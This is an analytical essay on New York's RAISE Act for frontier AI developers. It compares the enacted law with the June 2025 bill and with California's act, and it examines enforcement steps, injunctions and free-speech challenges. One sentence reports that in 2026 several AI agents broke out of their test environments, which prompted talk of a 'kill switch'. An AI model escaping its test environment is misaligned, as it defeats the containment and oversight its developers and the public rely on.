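The final law is softer than the June 2025 bill. It removed the state's power to challenge a release as too dangerous and cut the most the state can seek for any violation to a tenth of the earlier amount. It also gave developers more than nine extra months before it applied to them. The law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, calls the result "narrower and less punitive" than the June version.

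The strongest objection to that verdict is that the amended Act adds several things to the June 2025 bill, including registration, regular summaries of internal risk, an office that can make rules and a clear duty for developers to follow their own frameworks. These could matter a great deal if DIGIT uses them well. But most of them help the state learn what developers are doing, and they don't let it object to a release that a developer's own framework permits. Halving the casualty threshold means developers must consider more risks, but it doesn't restrict how they respond to them.

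The switch from computing costs to revenue made the law easier on some developers abroad. One of Lapowsky's sources said dropping the distillation clause "let China off the hook", since the clause was aimed at companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the outputs of others. This is somewhat exaggerated, because a Chinese laboratory that belongs to a group with more than $500 million in revenue could still be a large frontier developer if its model exceeded the computing threshold and operated in New York. An independent laboratory with little revenue would mostly escape the law, but New York would have had trouble collecting a fine from it under either version.

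The amended Act is tougher than California's on three points in the table: the maximum fine for repeat violations, the deadline for incident reports, and an office's power to make rules. The two laws match on four others, and New York's starts a year later. The three advantages are smaller than they look. The shorter deadline applies to almost the same narrow list of incidents, and the higher maximum fine applies only after a developer's first violation. DIGIT's power to make rules is probably the most valuable gain, since the office could add reporting duties without new legislation.

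New York's protections for whistleblowers are weaker than California's. The sponsors removed the bill's whistleblower section, but Bores's office told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the conduct in it. Many employees of large AI developers have California's protections anyway, since most of those companies are based there.

### Were the June duties too vague?

The ban on releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" drew the most criticism. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an unreasonable risk. In its view, this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" and left the legislature and the public with little say in what the law required.

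The concern is real. If a model raised the yearly chance of a deadly pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, reasonable people could disagree about whether that was acceptable. The developer would have to decide before release, knowing that an ambitious attorney general might disagree later. No court had applied such a test to a frontier model.

Under the June 2025 bill, the attorney general could have chosen whom to sue, as prosecutors and regulators always can, but a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Reason Foundation's article also predicts that agencies would define "unreasonable risk" through rulemaking, although the bill gave no agency that power. The amended Act gives rulemaking power to DIGIT, an office under the governor. Anyone worried about officials writing AI policy without the legislature should therefore have mixed feelings about the rewrite.

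Bores defended the ban as a narrow rule for companies that already know about a danger. He told WRVO that a developer "shouldn't release their model" if its own tests show an unreasonable risk, and compared releasing it anyway to tobacco companies selling cigarettes after they knew cigarettes caused cancer. His argument is persuasive for the worst cases, but the bill would also have covered a developer that tested carelessly and found nothing.

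Anyone can download and alter an open model, and its developer can't take it back. In a letter two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, argued that the bill required them to predict an indefinite range of uses and would be "a de facto ban" on large open releases in New York.

The sponsors had already tried to limit this problem. Under the New York State Senate's "A" print of early June, a harm caused by somebody else was attributed to the developer if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the version that passed, the harm was attributed to the developer only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could have prevented it by reasonable means. The AI Alliance objected that these tests were untested. Courts have long used similar tests in injury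 cases, but it was uncertain how they would apply to a downloaded model, and a cautious company might well have kept its model private.

Even if the ban was too vague, Hochul and the legislators could have fixed it by listing factors for a court to weigh, or by banning releases only when a developer's own test results exceeded a published threshold. Instead, they gave developers certainty by removing the ban, which ended the duty.

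### Would a milder law survive better in court?

A law that copies an existing statute and contains no ban gives opponents less to attack. This is a sensible argument for the rewrite, although Hochul's account of the agreement doesn't mention it. The clause limiting the Act to models with some connection to New York was already in the June 2025 bill, so it is not a benefit of the new text, though MultiState suggests it could help against a claim that the state is regulating business elsewhere.

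The amended Act can still be challenged on other grounds. DWT expects the federal government to argue that requiring frameworks and disclosures violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. That argument applies to the amended Act at least as much as to the June 2025 bill, since disclosure is now most of what the law requires. The changes probably reduced the legal risk, but how much depends on which challenge a court hears.

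### Should New York and California have the same rules?

The best argument for the governor's approach is that developers and the public benefit from one set of rules. Samuels told WRVO that if New York copied California, "there would be a de facto national standard", because every major technology company operates in both states. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the agreement for reducing "patchwork policy".

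Under the June 2025 bill, a developer would have needed to check its safety document against two definitions of large-scale harm and keep two lists of reportable incidents. This would have been a nuisance, but companies that spend more than $100 million on training can afford the extra lawyers. The two laws also did not conflict, since a company that reported everything on both lists within 72 hours would have met both deadlines.

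New York could also have set a national standard by itself. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* predicted that the June bill would do so, because it covered any frontier model operating in the state and few developers would give up the New York market. Developers wanted uniform rules, but that doesn't explain why they also wanted the milder of the two available versions.

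Critics added that a copy of California's act would achieve almost nothing, because that act regulates companies as a whole and its frameworks and reports already protect people in New York. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the governor's draft and vetoing the bill. That is a slight overstatement, since even an exact copy would have let New York's attorney general sue when California's attorney general chose not to. But the criticism does show why the sponsors fought for provisions that California's act lacked.

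The longer-term worry was that copying California's act, which "was always meant to be a floor" in the words of another of these objections, would turn it into a ceiling. Some people had already proposed the act as the model for a federal law. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that the two states' laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

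Events in 2026 have made a ceiling less likely. In September, after several AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Hochul said New York could look into requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. Spangler reports that California's governor had made similar proposals. If California strengthens its law, as OpenAI has asked it to, the case for uniform rules will favor strengthening New York's law too.

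## What steps could the state take against a developer that does not comply?

If a developer fails to register, New York can escalate gradually to a daily penalty. If a developer breaks its own safety framework, the state has fewer options. DIGIT can ask questions, but after that the attorney general must investigate and then settle or sue. A settlement is probably the state's most useful tool, because a developer can agree to changes that go well beyond a fine. A developer that refuses to settle could keep its model on the market during years of litigation, unless a judge ordered it to stop.

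### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only when milder ones fail. They illustrated this with an *enforcement pyramid*. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators use it most often. The levels above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending a company's license and revoking it.

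Persuasion comes first partly because it takes few resources, and partly because many companies break rules through confusion or carelessness and will fix the problem when someone points it out. If the regulator punishes such a company immediately, its managers may stop sharing information and start arguing over every requirement. But some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades, so the regulator must also be able and willing to take harsher steps.

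The threat also has to be credible, so the regulator needs sanctions of several sizes. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company $2 million. If the regulator would impose a $5 million penalty half the time, the expected cost of skipping is $2.5 million, and the company is better off running the test. But suppose the regulator's only sanction is closing the company, which would cost it $500 million. The regulator would almost never do that over one missed test. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $500,000, and the company saves money by skipping the test. A regulator with a large gap between its sanctions may therefore be unable to deter ordinary misconduct effectively.

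### Criticisms of the pyramid

Gunningham and Grabosky's *Smart Regulation* (1998) makes the criticism most relevant to AI, which is that gradual escalation is a bad approach when one failure could be catastrophic. A nuclear plant might explode while the regulator is still deciding how far to go. Defenders of the pyramid reply that starting with persuasion is only a presumption, and that a regulator facing a grave danger should start higher up. That is a good reply if the regulator has a strong measure that works quickly, but New York may not have one.

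Baldwin and Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators have to consider how a company thinks, their own resources and legal powers, and how their tools interact, as well as how the company responds to sanctions. A developer might miss a deadline because its safety team and its lawyers don't talk to each other, and a bigger fine may not fix that. Supporters of the pyramid would say that the early conversations are supposed to uncover such problems. In New York, though, DIGIT would hold those conversations and the attorney general would bring the lawsuit.

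Other critics object that the pyramid is unfair, because two companies that commit the same breach can receive different penalties if one is more cooperative. This seems a modest problem, since courts often treat cooperation as a reason for leniency. But the RAISE Act bases penalties on the "severity of the violation" and doesn't mention the violator's attitude, so a court might have less room to reward cooperation than the attorney general has when she settles.

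A regulator also needs political support to carry out its threats. To address this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a role in enforcement, including the power to sue when the regulator would not. The amended Act gives private parties, including such groups, no right to sue over violations.

### New York's ladder

The table lists the possible steps, based mainly on the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act. The times are rough estimates because the Act is not yet in force. The state can skip steps, and some apply only to certain breaches.

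| Step | Who acts | What triggers it | Evidence and procedure | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the developer's named contact | DIGIT or another government body | Any concern | None; the developer need not answer | Days or weeks |
| Guidance or a new reporting rule | DIGIT | A problem that affects several developers | Public notice and comment for a rule | Weeks for guidance, several months for a rule |
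| Absence from the public list | DIGIT | No disclosure statement on file | None | Immediate |
| Penalty of $1,000 a day | DIGIT | A missing or false disclosure statement | Notice and a hearing | Two to six months |
| Referral to the attorney general | DIGIT | A report or summary that suggests a breach | DIGIT's own judgment | Days or months; no deadline |
| Investigation | Attorney general | A referral, a tip or a published document | Subpoenas, which the developer can contest | Six to 18 months |
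| Negotiated settlement | Attorney general and developer | Grounds for a lawsuit | Consent of both sides | Weeks or months of negotiation |
| Suit for a first violation | Attorney general | A failure listed in section 1427 | Proof that the breach is more likely than not | One to three years, plus appeals |
| Suits for later violations | Attorney general | A further listed failure | The same proof, and perhaps an earlier judgment | One to three years each |

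### What DIGIT can do

DIGIT's mildest step is to call or write to the contact the developer named when it registered. This may be enough when a framework omits a required subject or a quarterly summary is late. The developer can ignore the call or letter, but doing so gives DIGIT a reason to refer the matter to the attorney general.

If several developers make the same mistake, DIGIT can publish guidance explaining what it expects, but guidance is not binding in the way a formal rule is. Section 1427 allows a penalty when a large developer fails to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", and a document required by a DIGIT rule would arguably qualify. A rule might therefore turn a request that developers could ignore into a duty with a maximum penalty of $1 million. But adopting a rule would take months, the rule would apply to every developer, and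 the state could not use it to punish conduct from before it took effect.

DIGIT's public list of registered developers puts mild pressure on companies to register, but not to meet the Act's other requirements. A developer that registered on time and then ignored its safety framework would stay on the list, and the Act has no procedure for removing it.

DIGIT must notify the developer and hold a hearing before it imposes the daily penalty. The evidence should be simple in most cases, since DIGIT knows whether it has received a statement. A dispute about a hidden owner or the $500 million revenue threshold would take longer. The penalty covers each day that the developer fails to file, so the days before the hearing should count, and the developer would gain nothing from delay. The developer would normally have four months to challenge the decision in court.

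A deliberate lie to DIGIT could also be a crime. New York's Penal Law makes it an offense to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information. This offense would not cover a developer that broke its framework and admitted it. The state's Executive Law, as published in Justia's *2019 New York Laws* (2019), lets the superintendent of financial services ask the attorney general to investigate and prosecute indictable offenses connected with the department. The RAISE Act has no criminal penalties, so the false-filing offense is the closest New York comes to the pyramid's criminal level.

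### How the attorney general can investigate

The attorney general can act without a referral. She can read a developer's framework and transparency reports, and employees can contact her directly. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on Fingerlakes1.com, explains that people can submit information anonymously through her whistleblower portal. An anonymous message would be weak evidence at trial, but she could use it to decide which documents to demand.

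The attorney general's main power to demand them comes from section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers "repeated" or "persistent" illegality in business. "Repeated" includes any separate and distinct illegal act that a business commits again, so a developer with three breaches qualifies. It is less clear that a developer with a single finished breach does. But she doesn't have to prove repeated violations before she investigates. In *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens Inc v Lefkowitz* (reproduced by the legal database Cetient), an older case about a sewing-machine retailer, a New York court held that the attorney general could issue subpoenas to find out whether a business was complying with the law.

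A developer might delay an investigation by objecting that the RAISE Act does not mention section 63(12), while other parts of the General Business Law do. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863*, for example, shows an article that treats repeated violations as persistent illegality and expressly provides for subpoenas. The objection seems unlikely to block the investigation, because section 63(12) applies to illegal business conduct in general and the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies, but a court would need time to reject it.

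Section 63(8) also lets the attorney general, with the governor's approval, inquire into matters of "public peace, public safety and public justice". A person who disobeys a subpoena in such an inquiry without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. All public officers must also give her any information they have that she requests. That should include DIGIT's confidential incident reports, even though the RAISE Act normally lets DIGIT decide whether to forward them. DIGIT might argue that the RAISE Act controls because it is newer and more specific, but a governor who had approved the inquiry could have the superintendent hand over the reports.

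The drawback is that the governor can refuse. Spangler quotes Governor Hochul's spokesperson as saying she "will use every tool at her disposal to keep New Yorkers safe". But a future governor with closer ties to the industry might refuse, and the attorney general would then have to rely on DIGIT's cooperation and her ordinary subpoenas.

### Settlement as an enforcement tool

When the attorney general has authority to sue, section 63(15) lets her instead accept an *assurance of discontinuance*, a written agreement in which a company promises to stop breaking the law. She doesn't need a judge's approval, and the company may also agree to pay the costs of her investigation. Because section 1427 gives her authority to sue large frontier developers, she can use assurances under the RAISE Act even though the Act doesn't mention them.

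If the company later breaks the agreement, evidence of that breach is *prima facie* proof that it violated the underlying law, so a court will treat the violation as proved unless the company produces evidence against it. This would help the attorney general enforce a developer's framework, where the hardest question may be what a vague commitment required. The agreement could replace "we consult outside experts as appropriate" with "an outside evaluator will test each new model for 20 working days before release". If the developer then released a model after 10 days of testing, the violation would be much easier to prove.

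One example is an agreement with the vision insurance company EyeMed. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* states that the office investigated a data security incident under section 63(12) and other laws, and sets out the office's findings and the agreed relief. Someone broke into an EyeMed email account in June 2020, and the attorney general announced the settlement about 19 months later, in January 2022. EyeMed paid $600,000 and agreed to improve its security.

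DFS brought its own case over the same break-in and announced a $4.5 million settlement with EyeMed in October 2022. It could act alongside the attorney general because it licensed EyeMed and had a cybersecurity rule that applied to the company. DFS would have no equivalent power over an AI developer, so the attorney general would have to obtain any penalty or settlement alone.

A settlement could give the state much of what the legislature left out of the amended Act. The developer might agree to an annual audit, let the attorney general read its unredacted framework, report escapes that hurt nobody, or keep a model off the market until an evaluator has tested it. Section 1427 authorizes only a civil penalty, so a lawsuit based on it alone would produce none of these commitments.

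State law (Section 63(16)) generally prevents a state official from agreeing to a settlement that lets the official, the company or a third party decide how to spend what the company pays. The attorney general therefore could not settle a case by having a developer pay $5 million into a safety research fund of her choosing. The developer could probably still hire an evaluator for its own models, since it would be buying a service that helps it comply.

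The attorney general should also be careful about how an assurance describes the developer's past conduct. Companies often settle without admitting that they broke the law. If a developer did that and then violated the Act again, it could argue that the new violation was its first, for which the maximum penalty is $1 million. She could prevent this by insisting on an admission, or on a term that treats any later violation as "subsequent".

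How much a developer will concede depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. A maximum fine of a few million dollars gives the attorney general limited leverage. She gains more from the threat of publicity, an intrusive investigation and the wider remedies under section 63(12). In *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)*, Allen and Vacco (2024), the latter a former New York attorney general, warn businesses that those remedies can include giving up profits, extra reporting requirements and even receivership, in which a court puts someone else in charge of a company's assets. Receivership is hard to imagine for a missed safety evaluation, but a developer could reasonably worry about new reporting requirements.

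PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), published before the chapter amendment passed, told developers to expect "document-intensive reviews" and possible consent orders. DFS often uses consent orders with banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act does not give DIGIT the examination powers that usually lead to them. DIGIT might still settle a registration case by consent order. If a developer breached its framework, the equivalent settlement would be an assurance negotiated by the attorney general.

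### Going to court

If talks fail, the attorney general can sue under section 1427. She must show that the defendant is a large frontier developer and that it probably committed one of the listed failures. Some failures are easy to prove, such as not publishing a transparency report. Proving that a developer broke its own framework may require internal emails, test records and testimony from engineers, which she would get through subpoenas or discovery.

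The Act lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. If an outside hacker caused an incident, for example, the developer might use that argument to seek a lower penalty. The argument would be a poor defense to a late report, because the duty to tell DIGIT does not depend on who caused the incident.

New York's general time limit for suits over statutory penalties is three years, so the attorney general probably has that long to file. She could file sooner if the published evidence were strong enough and use discovery to get the rest. Discovery, motions and a possible trial would still take a year or more, and either side could appeal. If she wins, collecting the money should be fairly easy, at least from an American company with bank accounts and customers in the state.

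For a later violation, the attorney general can seek up to $3 million. If courts apply that maximum only after a judgment on an earlier violation, a developer will have a reason to drag out the first case.

### A developer that cooperates

The developer in the earlier example released a model in February 2027 without the outside evaluation its framework required, and falsely announced in March that it had followed the framework. It also took two weeks to report an incident, which we assume it learned of on 3 May and reported on 17 May. We also assume that it had registered properly in December.

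The report has to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer learned of it. On 20 May, DIGIT asks the developer's contact for the second date, and the contact replies a week later that staff knew about the incident on 3 May. The company's lawyers start an internal review and find the missing evaluation and the false announcement. In June, the developer tells DIGIT about both, publishes a correction and hires an evaluator to test the February model.

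DIGIT refers the case in July. The developer gives the ASSET unit documents and interviews without a subpoena, and by December it signs an assurance. It might pay a few hundred thousand dollars, promise an outside evaluation of every new model for three years, and set up a system for reporting incidents on weekends. The case would end seven months after the late report, much faster than the EyeMed case did, but here the developer has admitted the facts.

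This is a good result for the state, which has an evaluation of a model already in use and better safeguards for the next one. The developer has avoided a suit that could have cost it up to $7 million, or $3 million on its own reading of the Act.

But a cautious lawyer might have advised the developer not to answer DIGIT so frankly. DIGIT can't promise that the attorney general won't sue, and the Act gives no credit for volunteering information. When the developer described the February and March breaches, it gave the state evidence that the state might otherwise never have found. The two offices could make cooperation safer by publishing a policy, for example that a developer which reports its own breach within 30 days will normally be offered a settlement. Without such a policy, the early conversations that Ayres and Braithwaite considered valuable could be short and dominated by lawyers.

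### A developer that refuses

Suppose the same developer ignores DIGIT's question and keeps the February model available. DIGIT cannot fine the developer for not answering. It cannot impose the daily penalty either, because the developer is properly registered. In July, DIGIT sends the incident report to the attorney general.

She issues subpoenas in August. The developer asks a court to cancel them, arguing that they are too broad and that the February model's safety tests are trade secrets. The court rejects most of the challenge in December, and the documents arrive in early 2028. She offers an assurance, but the developer turns it down. She sues in April 2028 over all three breaches and wins in late 2029, and the developer appeals.

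By then, more than two and a half years have passed since the developer released the model without an evaluation, and the developer has probably replaced the model several times. Even if the court imposes the full $7 million, nothing in section 1427 makes the developer carry out the missing evaluation.

If the developer released four more models without evaluations in the meantime, the attorney general could also seek up to $12 million for those, on her reading of "subsequent". She would have to add them to the existing case or bring another one. Keeping the February model online would probably not count as a new violation each day, so the fine would not grow just because the developer kept earning money from it.

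A developer that also let its registration lapse would drop off the public list and owe $1,000 a day. The state could punish the lapse quickly and easily, but the penalty would add only $365,000 a year. A calculating company would therefore file its paperwork on time, pay whatever fines the court eventually ordered, and carry on as before. New York's monetary penalties would do little to deter such a company unless they were large enough to affect its decisions.

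### Where the ladder has gaps

The biggest gap in the state's options is between a question from DIGIT and an investigation by the attorney general. DIGIT can't formally order a developer to follow a framework, require an outside audit, or impose a modest fine for skipping a safety test, but it can penalize a developer for leaving an owner off a form. This is backwards, because a skipped test could be far more dangerous than an incomplete form.

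The attorney general can partly fill this gap by sending a warning letter or offering a quick settlement instead of conducting a full investigation every time. But a warning letter would have no legal force, and the ASSET unit has many other laws to enforce. Developers may reasonably doubt that the unit will pursue a small breach, which would give them less reason to respond to a warning.

Dividing the work between two agencies creates another gap. DIGIT is likely to notice a late report first, while the attorney general may hear first from an employee about a skipped evaluation. Each agency might think the breach it knows about is too minor to pursue, unaware that the same developer committed the other. A written agreement to share everything would easily solve this, but none appears to be public.

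The state's most severe step is a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The total can keep growing, but only as the attorney general proves new violations. The legislature could have doubled the maximum with each violation, or let a court require outside supervision after a third.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October that would allow stronger steps. State-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, and DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model in New York.

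The examiners would do most to fill the gap in the middle of the state's enforcement options. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that experts must be able to evaluate companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". An examiner might discover the skipped evaluation within weeks, without an employee having to come forward. A limit on computing power is much harsher, and DIGIT would probably hesitate to use it over one missed test. The bill would work better if DIGIT could also order a developer to fix the problem, backed by a moderate fine. Like other bills from this term, the bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it first.

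### Did the June 2025 bill have a better ladder?

The amended Act is clearly better on registration. The June 2025 bill had no register, daily penalty or rulemaking office, so the attorney general would have had few options between sending a letter and filing a lawsuit. She could have accepted an assurance under the Executive Law, as she can now.

For dangerous conduct, the June bill had a better sequence of enforcement steps as well as a higher maximum sanction. Incident reports would have gone straight to the attorney general (DLA Piper, 2025). In the example, she would have had the late report on 17 May and could have demanded the unredacted safety protocol the same week, without a subpoena. Because she would have handled both the first inquiry and any settlement or lawsuit, a developer could have negotiated with her from the start.

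The bill would have let the attorney general seek a court order as well as a penalty, and it would have banned unreasonably risky releases. These provisions and the higher maximum fines would have strengthened her position in settlement talks. A developer is more likely to agree to an outside evaluation if the alternative is a suit over whether it may release the model at all.

But her threat would have been less certain to work than it looks. The ban's terms were vague, so a developer with good lawyers might have expected to win in court and refused to settle.

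The June 2025 bill would not have made the defiant developer's case much faster either. It would have removed the wait for a referral, which took about two months in the example, and some of the fight over subpoenas, but the lawsuit would still have taken a year or more. Both versions lack a quick, moderate sanction for a broken safety commitment, despite the larger fines in the June bill.

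## Can New York make a developer stop, and what could block it?

New York could probably get a court order against a developer that refuses to register, repeatedly breaks its safety framework, or misleads the public about its safety work. The state would have to rely on older, broader statutes, because the amended Act authorizes only money penalties. No statute clearly lets the state stop a dangerous release that the developer's framework permits. A developer could also challenge the Act under the US Constitution, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override it.

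### The deleted injunction clause

The New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill would have let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as a fine. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a declaration is a ruling on what the law requires. Because the bill banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, she could have asked a judge to keep a dangerous model off the market. Developers had to publish their safety protocols before deploying a model, so she might sometimes have been able to act before the release.

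The amended Act drops this clause. Section 1427 lets the attorney general sue only "to recover a civil penalty". Legal summaries from 2025 may therefore be out of date. For example, the law firm Willkie (2025) listed injunctive relief among the attorney general's powers, which was correct for the June 2025 bill but not for the law that takes effect in January.

The loss of declaratory relief matters less, because New York's civil procedure rules let the state's main trial court issue a declaration in any genuine legal dispute. For example, the attorney general could ask the court whether a developer may drop a safety commitment before it publishes the change. A declaration would settle the question but would not order the developer to do anything.

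### Registration as an incomplete license

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it registers. DIGIT can't refuse or revoke a registration on safety grounds, so the rule doesn't work as a safety license. A developer meets the requirement by filing its form and paying its share of DIGIT's costs, however dangerous its model is.

DIGIT might try to make registration stricter by requiring a senior officer to certify in the disclosure statement that the company is following its framework. A developer that refused to certify would arguably have no valid statement and could not lawfully operate. The developer would object, on strong grounds, that DIGIT was turning a registration form into a safety license that the legislature never created.

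The Act also doesn't say who can make an unregistered developer stop operating. DIGIT can only impose the $1,000 daily penalty and collect unpaid fees. To enforce the ban on operating, the attorney general would need a statute that provides for injunctions.

### Repeated or persistent illegality

The Attorney General's best candidate for making a developer stop is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which also supports her subpoenas. It lets her ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. "Repeated" covers separate illegal acts as well as conduct that affects more than one person, and "persistent" covers an illegal act that continues. She can apply to the court on five days' notice, and the judge can stop either the illegal acts or the business activity.

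The state can seek an injunction even if the law that the business broke does not provide for one. The amended Act says a large frontier developer "shall" comply with its framework, so breaking the framework is illegal even though the developer wrote it.

The state could most easily get a shutdown order against a developer that operates without registering, because the illegal act continues every day. A judge could order the developer to stop operating its model in New York until it registers, whether or not the model is safe. But the developer could end the case by filing the form and paying its fees.

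In the earlier example, the release without an evaluation and the false announcement each count as "repeated" because they affected many people, though the developer might argue that the word means doing the same thing again and that its three breaches were different. A single late report would be a weaker basis for an injunction, since the breach is over and may have affected nobody outside the company. A single skipped evaluation falls in between. The attorney general would call the breach persistent for as long as the model stayed on the market, while the developer would say that it broke its promise once, when it released the model.

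The attorney general could also use Section 63(12) against smaller frontier developers, which face no penalty under the amended Act. A small developer that repeatedly hid incidents would still be breaking the law, so the attorney general could ask a judge to order it to report them.

The leading case on injunctions under this section is *People v. Greenberg* (2016). The state had sued Maurice Greenberg, the former head of the insurer AIG, over transactions that made the company's finances look healthier than they were. New York's highest court held that the state did not have to prove irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair, to get a permanent injunction. When a statute authorizes the attorney general to seek an injunction for the public, she has to show a reasonable likelihood that the violations will continue. So she would not have to prove that a skipped evaluation was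 about to cause a catastrophe. This route can be slow, though. The state sued Greenberg in 2005 and settled in 2017.

Temporary orders can come much faster. Attorney General James sued Donald Trump and his company under section 63(12) in September 2022, accusing them of inflating the value of their assets. About six weeks later, a judge ordered that an independent monitor oversee the company's financial disclosures. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out the financial penalty of roughly $500 million but left the judge's other orders in place. A similar temporary order could place an outside evaluator at an AI company within months, if the attorney general already had enough evidence to show she was likely to win.

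This could change the outcome for the developer that refused to cooperate. The attorney general would still have had to wait until early 2028 for the company's documents, but she could have asked for a temporary order that spring instead of waiting for a judgment in late 2029.

If a judge ordered the developer only to follow its framework, the developer could delete the promise of an outside evaluation, publish the change with a justification, and comply without testing anything. The attorney general should therefore ask the judge to describe the required evaluation in the order itself.

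### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 349 of the General Business Law has long banned deceptive business practices. Governor Hochul signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on 19 December 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act. Since February 2026, the FAIR Act has let the attorney general act against "unfair" and "abusive" practices too. The attorney general can seek an injunction when a company has engaged in such a practice or is about to, and doesn't have to show that the company did so repeatedly.

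A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Section 349 would fit well if a developer advertised a model as independently tested when nobody outside the company had seen it, but less well if the false statement were on page 60 of a technical document that customers never read. A judge could order the developer to correct the claim or stop using it to sell the model, but the developer could then keep selling the model with an honest description.

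Other states are already using laws of this kind. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. The suits don't depend on any statute about frontier models.

The new ban on unfair practices is New York's closest substitute for the deleted ban on risky releases. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If a developer's tests showed that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and its framework allowed the release anyway, the attorney general would argue that the victims of an attack could not have avoided their injuries.

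The developer could reasonably argue that the victims might not be its customers and that millions of people would benefit from the model. Its most important argument would be that a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack does not make the injury "likely" in the ordinary sense. The attorney general could respond that a small chance of thousands of deaths is itself a substantial injury to the public, but a judge might well think this stretches a consumer law too far.

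Section 349 also provides a complete defense for practices that comply with the rules of a federal agency that governs them. If the federal government adopted safety rules for frontier models, a developer that followed them could use this defense against a section 349 claim, but not against a RAISE Act claim.

### Does the deletion rule out an injunction?

A developer would argue that the state cannot get an injunction under section 63(12), because legislators gave up the RAISE Act's injunction clause in negotiations. When a legislature lists one remedy and deletes another, courts usually infer that it meant to exclude the second. The bill's history supports this reading, because the governor wanted to match California's act, which also provides only for civil penalties.

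The attorney general would point to section 1424 of the amended Act, under which the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", in the New York State Senate's text. Section 63(12) was already law when the legislature wrote that. She could add that the injunction clause was unnecessary because she already had the power to stop repeated illegality.

The developer could reply that the June 2025 bill contained both an injunction clause and the same sentence about existing remedies, so the sponsors evidently did not think the sentence was enough. The amended Act also drops the bill's clause stating that its violations section did not limit the application of other laws, but that clause added little to the sentence that remains.

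A court seems unlikely to read an injunction into section 1427 itself, because the text clearly provides only monetary remedies. The attorney general has a much stronger case under section 63(12), because she would be using an express power in another statute that the Act preserves, and courts are reluctant to find that a new law has implicitly limited an earlier one. Even then, a judge might be willing to require a missing evaluation but hesitate to take a model off the market, because the legislature removed that remedy.

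The sponsors' new bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would let the attorney general seek orders to halt dangerous activities. Developers may cite the bill as evidence that she lacks this power now. That evidence is weak, because legislators often write an existing power into law to remove doubt, and a bill from October 2026 shows little about what the legislature meant in March.

| Conduct | Could a court have stopped it under the June 2025 bill? | Could a court stop it now? |
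|---|---|---|
| Operating without registration | No, the bill required none | Probably, until the developer registers |
| A false public claim about safety | Yes, if the developer knew it was false and it concerned a required document | Probably, under section 349 |
| Several broken framework promises | Probably, through the duty to implement a safety protocol | Probably, under section 63(12) |
| One finished breach that affected few people | Possibly | Doubtful |
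| A dangerous release that the framework allows | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | Doubtful, and only as an "unfair" practice |

### The free-speech objection

A developer can go to federal court before the attorney general sues, argue that the Act is unconstitutional, and ask a judge to suspend enforcement against it while the case continues.

The most serious constitutional argument against the Act is probably that it forces companies to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts give states more latitude to require disclosures from businesses. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

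The main question is whether a safety framework is factual and uncontroversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court on the West Coast blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the reports forced companies to reveal opinions on contested subjects. An AI developer would argue that catastrophic risk is just as contested, and that New York is making it publish speculation that its own product could kill people.

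New York can reasonably answer that the Act requires a developer to describe what it does about certain risks, and allows it to write that it considers them negligible. The federal appeals court that covers New York has also been friendlier to mandatory disclosure. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, although calories are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

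The objection is weaker against incident reports than against the public summaries of risk assessments, which involve more judgment. An incident report contains a date and a plain description of an event, and it goes confidentially to a regulator. Governments require such reports from airlines, banks and drug companies. If a court struck down one duty, the amended Act's severability clause would keep the rest in force, so the state could lose the public summaries and still receive incident reports.

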